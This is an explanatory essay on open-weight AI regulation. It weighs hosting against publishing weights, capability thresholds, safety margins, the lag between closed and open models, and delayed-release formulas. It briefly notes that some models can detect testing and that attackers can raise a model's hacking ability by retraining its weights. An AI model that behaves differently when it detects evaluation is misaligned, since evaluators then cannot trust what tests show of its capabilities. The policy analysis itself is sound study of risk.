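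Gans disagrees less with Acemoglu and Lensman about AI models than their conclusions suggest. Gans's case for moving quickly is strongest for releases a provider can reverse, and Acemoglu and Lensman's case for patience is strongest for those it cannot. Together, these arguments favour hosting a model early and delaying publication of its weights. Hosting provides evidence of how customers use the model as provided, but not of what strangers would do after retraining the weights, so developers have to test for that themselves.

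### From a chance of danger to a capability threshold

To set a capability threshold, a regulator has to estimate how likely a model is to be dangerous at each level of capability. Suppose experts judge that a model scoring 40 out of 100 on a hacking test has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and that one scoring 60 has a 16% chance. Under the limits in the original example, a developer could publish a model scoring up to 40 and host one scoring up to 60.

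In a November 2026 risk framework for the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues also recommend a lower threshold for open weights. Their additional reason is that the same weights can do more harm once they are public. They therefore judge a hosted model as its provider runs it, but an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make by training it further.

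In the hacking example, a model might score 32 as its developer built it and 45 after testers have trained it further on attacks. The relevant score for publication is 45, which is too high. The developer could still host the model, because the hosting limit is 60. If it sold a fine-tuning service that let customers make the same changes, the relevant score for hosting would rise to 45, which is still under the limit.

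A regulator also needs a safety margin, because testers rarely find everything a model can do. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary tests, which only send a model questions and read its answers, show the least harm it could do at its worst. Testers get closer to the true worst case by altering the weights as an attacker would. Even then, some models can detect testing, and attackers will have better tools in two years than testers have today. If the regulator thinks attackers might eventually raise a model's score by 10 points, it should stop publication at a tested score of 30 instead of 40.

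A hosted model needs a smaller margin for later discoveries, because if a customer finds a way to raise its score by 10 points, the provider can block the method or withdraw the model.

The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish models in the green zone, which would pose an acceptable risk even if maliciously altered. They should release yellow-zone models in stages, host them or limit access to approved users, and suspend the release of red-zone models. These zones resemble the division into publishing, hosting and not releasing, but the framework gives no formula for how much lower the threshold for open weights should be. Developers should instead weigh a model's abilities, likely users and conditions of use against how well society can withstand the harm.

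That leaves a lot to the judgement of companies that want to publish. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, a leading publisher of open-weight models, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful staged release. The Firefox result shows that a model with this ability can pass its developer's own review, though it does not prove that Z.ai should have withheld the weights, since defenders can use the same ability.

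### How much warning do closed models give?

Regulators can often anticipate a dangerous capability in open models, because closed models have usually reached it some months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this lag by matching a new open model with an older closed one that performs about as well. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as a closed model released four months before it. On longer attacks against simulated networks, the comparable closed model was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

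Later measurements still show a lag. On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for hacking, based on GLM-5.3. In September, it found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. In May, it had estimated a four-month lag for general capability.

These figures depend on the choice of benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished, but by only four to six months on public ones. Developers may tune their models to the public benchmarks, so the shorter figures could understate the lag.

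Suppose hospitals need a year to protect their networks against a new kind of attack, and open models follow closed ones by six months. If officials act when a closed model first carries out the attack, an open model will be able to do it six months before the hospitals are ready. Officials would have to act six months earlier, when closed models are close to being able to carry out the attack. Tse and colleagues' framework includes early-warning levels, called yellow lines, for this purpose.

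The lag between closed and open models can be shorter or longer than the time attackers have to wait. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so many people who can download the model cannot use it properly. A well-funded group that can steal a closed model might not wait for an open one. The measured lag also starts at the closed model's release, when the company may already have had the model for months, so officials who can test models before release get more warning than the published figures suggest.

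### Host first, publish later

A developer can host a model first and publish its weights only if nothing alarming happens. Z.ai did a version of this with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings before Z.ai offered wider access through an API. The company published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

The trial has to be long enough for people to learn something and act on it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it began hosting the model. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2, a language model it announced in 2019. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender with early access has protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public:

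μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here *μ* is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, *λ* is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and *τ* is the length of early access in years. The table applies the formula to two cases. In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months on average and adversaries about a year. In the second case, defenders need two years and adversaries three months.

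| Length of early access | Baseline | Slow defenders, fast adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days, as with Kimi K3 | 7% | 1% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 264 days, as with GPT-2 | 66% | 11% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No time limit | 72% | 11% |

Neither company ran a trial of this kind, since Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to the public at once and OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 during its delay. The table shows only what delays of those lengths could achieve. Eleven days is too short for almost any defender, but extending a delay beyond about six months adds little. If defenders are slow, no delay helps much, and money to help hospitals install fixes would do more than keeping the model secret for another year.

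For this reason, Commey recommends tying publication to results, such as tested fixes and protected systems, instead of a date. For example, a regulator could allow publication once most hospitals have installed a particular set of fixes. Tse and colleagues likewise expect that a capability too dangerous to publish today could become acceptable as society's defences improve. They also suggest that people who study open models may find and fix enough problems to justify raising the thresholds.

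### The case against a lower threshold for open weights

Restrictions can be hard to reverse too. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, warns that governments acting on incomplete information may lock in badly designed rules. The OECD similarly points out that a company that buys specialised equipment to comply with an environmental rule cannot get its money back if the rule proves unnecessary.

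Temporary hosting may also become permanent. Commey points out that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue whether or not it improves security, so a company may find reasons to keep postponing publication. In the two-period example, suppose that a delay permanently drives away researchers and small firms, at a further cost of $5 million. Hosting then costs $7 million in total, which raises the limit for publishing from 2.2% to 7.8% and lowers the limit for hosting to 11.8%. A regulator could reduce the risk of permanent hosting by letting each restriction expire unless officials renew it and explain why.

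Delay also harms defenders, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to help it investigate the July attack. Commey suggests that hospitals and other critical organisations keep an approved model on their own computers, or arrange emergency access with a provider in advance. Either arrangement would reduce the harm from withholding weights from everyone else, but someone has to decide who qualifies, and a small clinic is less likely to get approval than a national laboratory.

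The prospect of strict rules can also discourage work on harmless products. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell 35% after it appeared that product liability might be extended.

A low threshold holds back many safe models. At the 2.2% limit, only one model in 45 is dangerous, so the regulator delays 44 safe ones to catch it. That is reasonable in the example because hosting all 45 costs $90 million, which equals the net loss prevented by withdrawing the dangerous one. If the regulator banned all 45 outright, users would lose $880 million in benefits from the 44 safe models over the two periods. A low threshold for publishing is therefore much harder to defend for a university group that can't afford to host its model than for a developer that can.

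Existing law often treats open models more leniently than closed ones. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless it classes them as posing systemic risk. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how a developer would respond to such exemptions. In its theoretical analysis, a developer with a strong model prefers to keep it closed and charge for access, while a developer with a weaker one gains more from letting others improve it. The regulator can change these choices through the definition of "open" or the penalty for not meeting it. Which works better depends on how good the model already is.

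If real companies behave this way, many developers of the strongest models will host them rather than release the weights, whatever the threshold, and a lower threshold for open weights will mainly affect companies trying to catch up. Many of those are Chinese, and as Commey notes, American chip controls cannot stop them from publishing weights they have already trained. If one of them publishes, an American developer that withheld the weights of a similar model will have delayed their availability by only a few months, and its users will switch to the foreign model.

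A lower threshold adopted by one country is therefore most useful for models that are clearly ahead of every open model, because they have no open substitute yet. Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive testing for open releases that would exceed the best closed models, and ask for much less from those well below them. Z.ai helped write their framework, which suggests that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts a lower threshold for open weights in principle, but the framework is voluntary and not all of Z.ai's competitors have adopted it.
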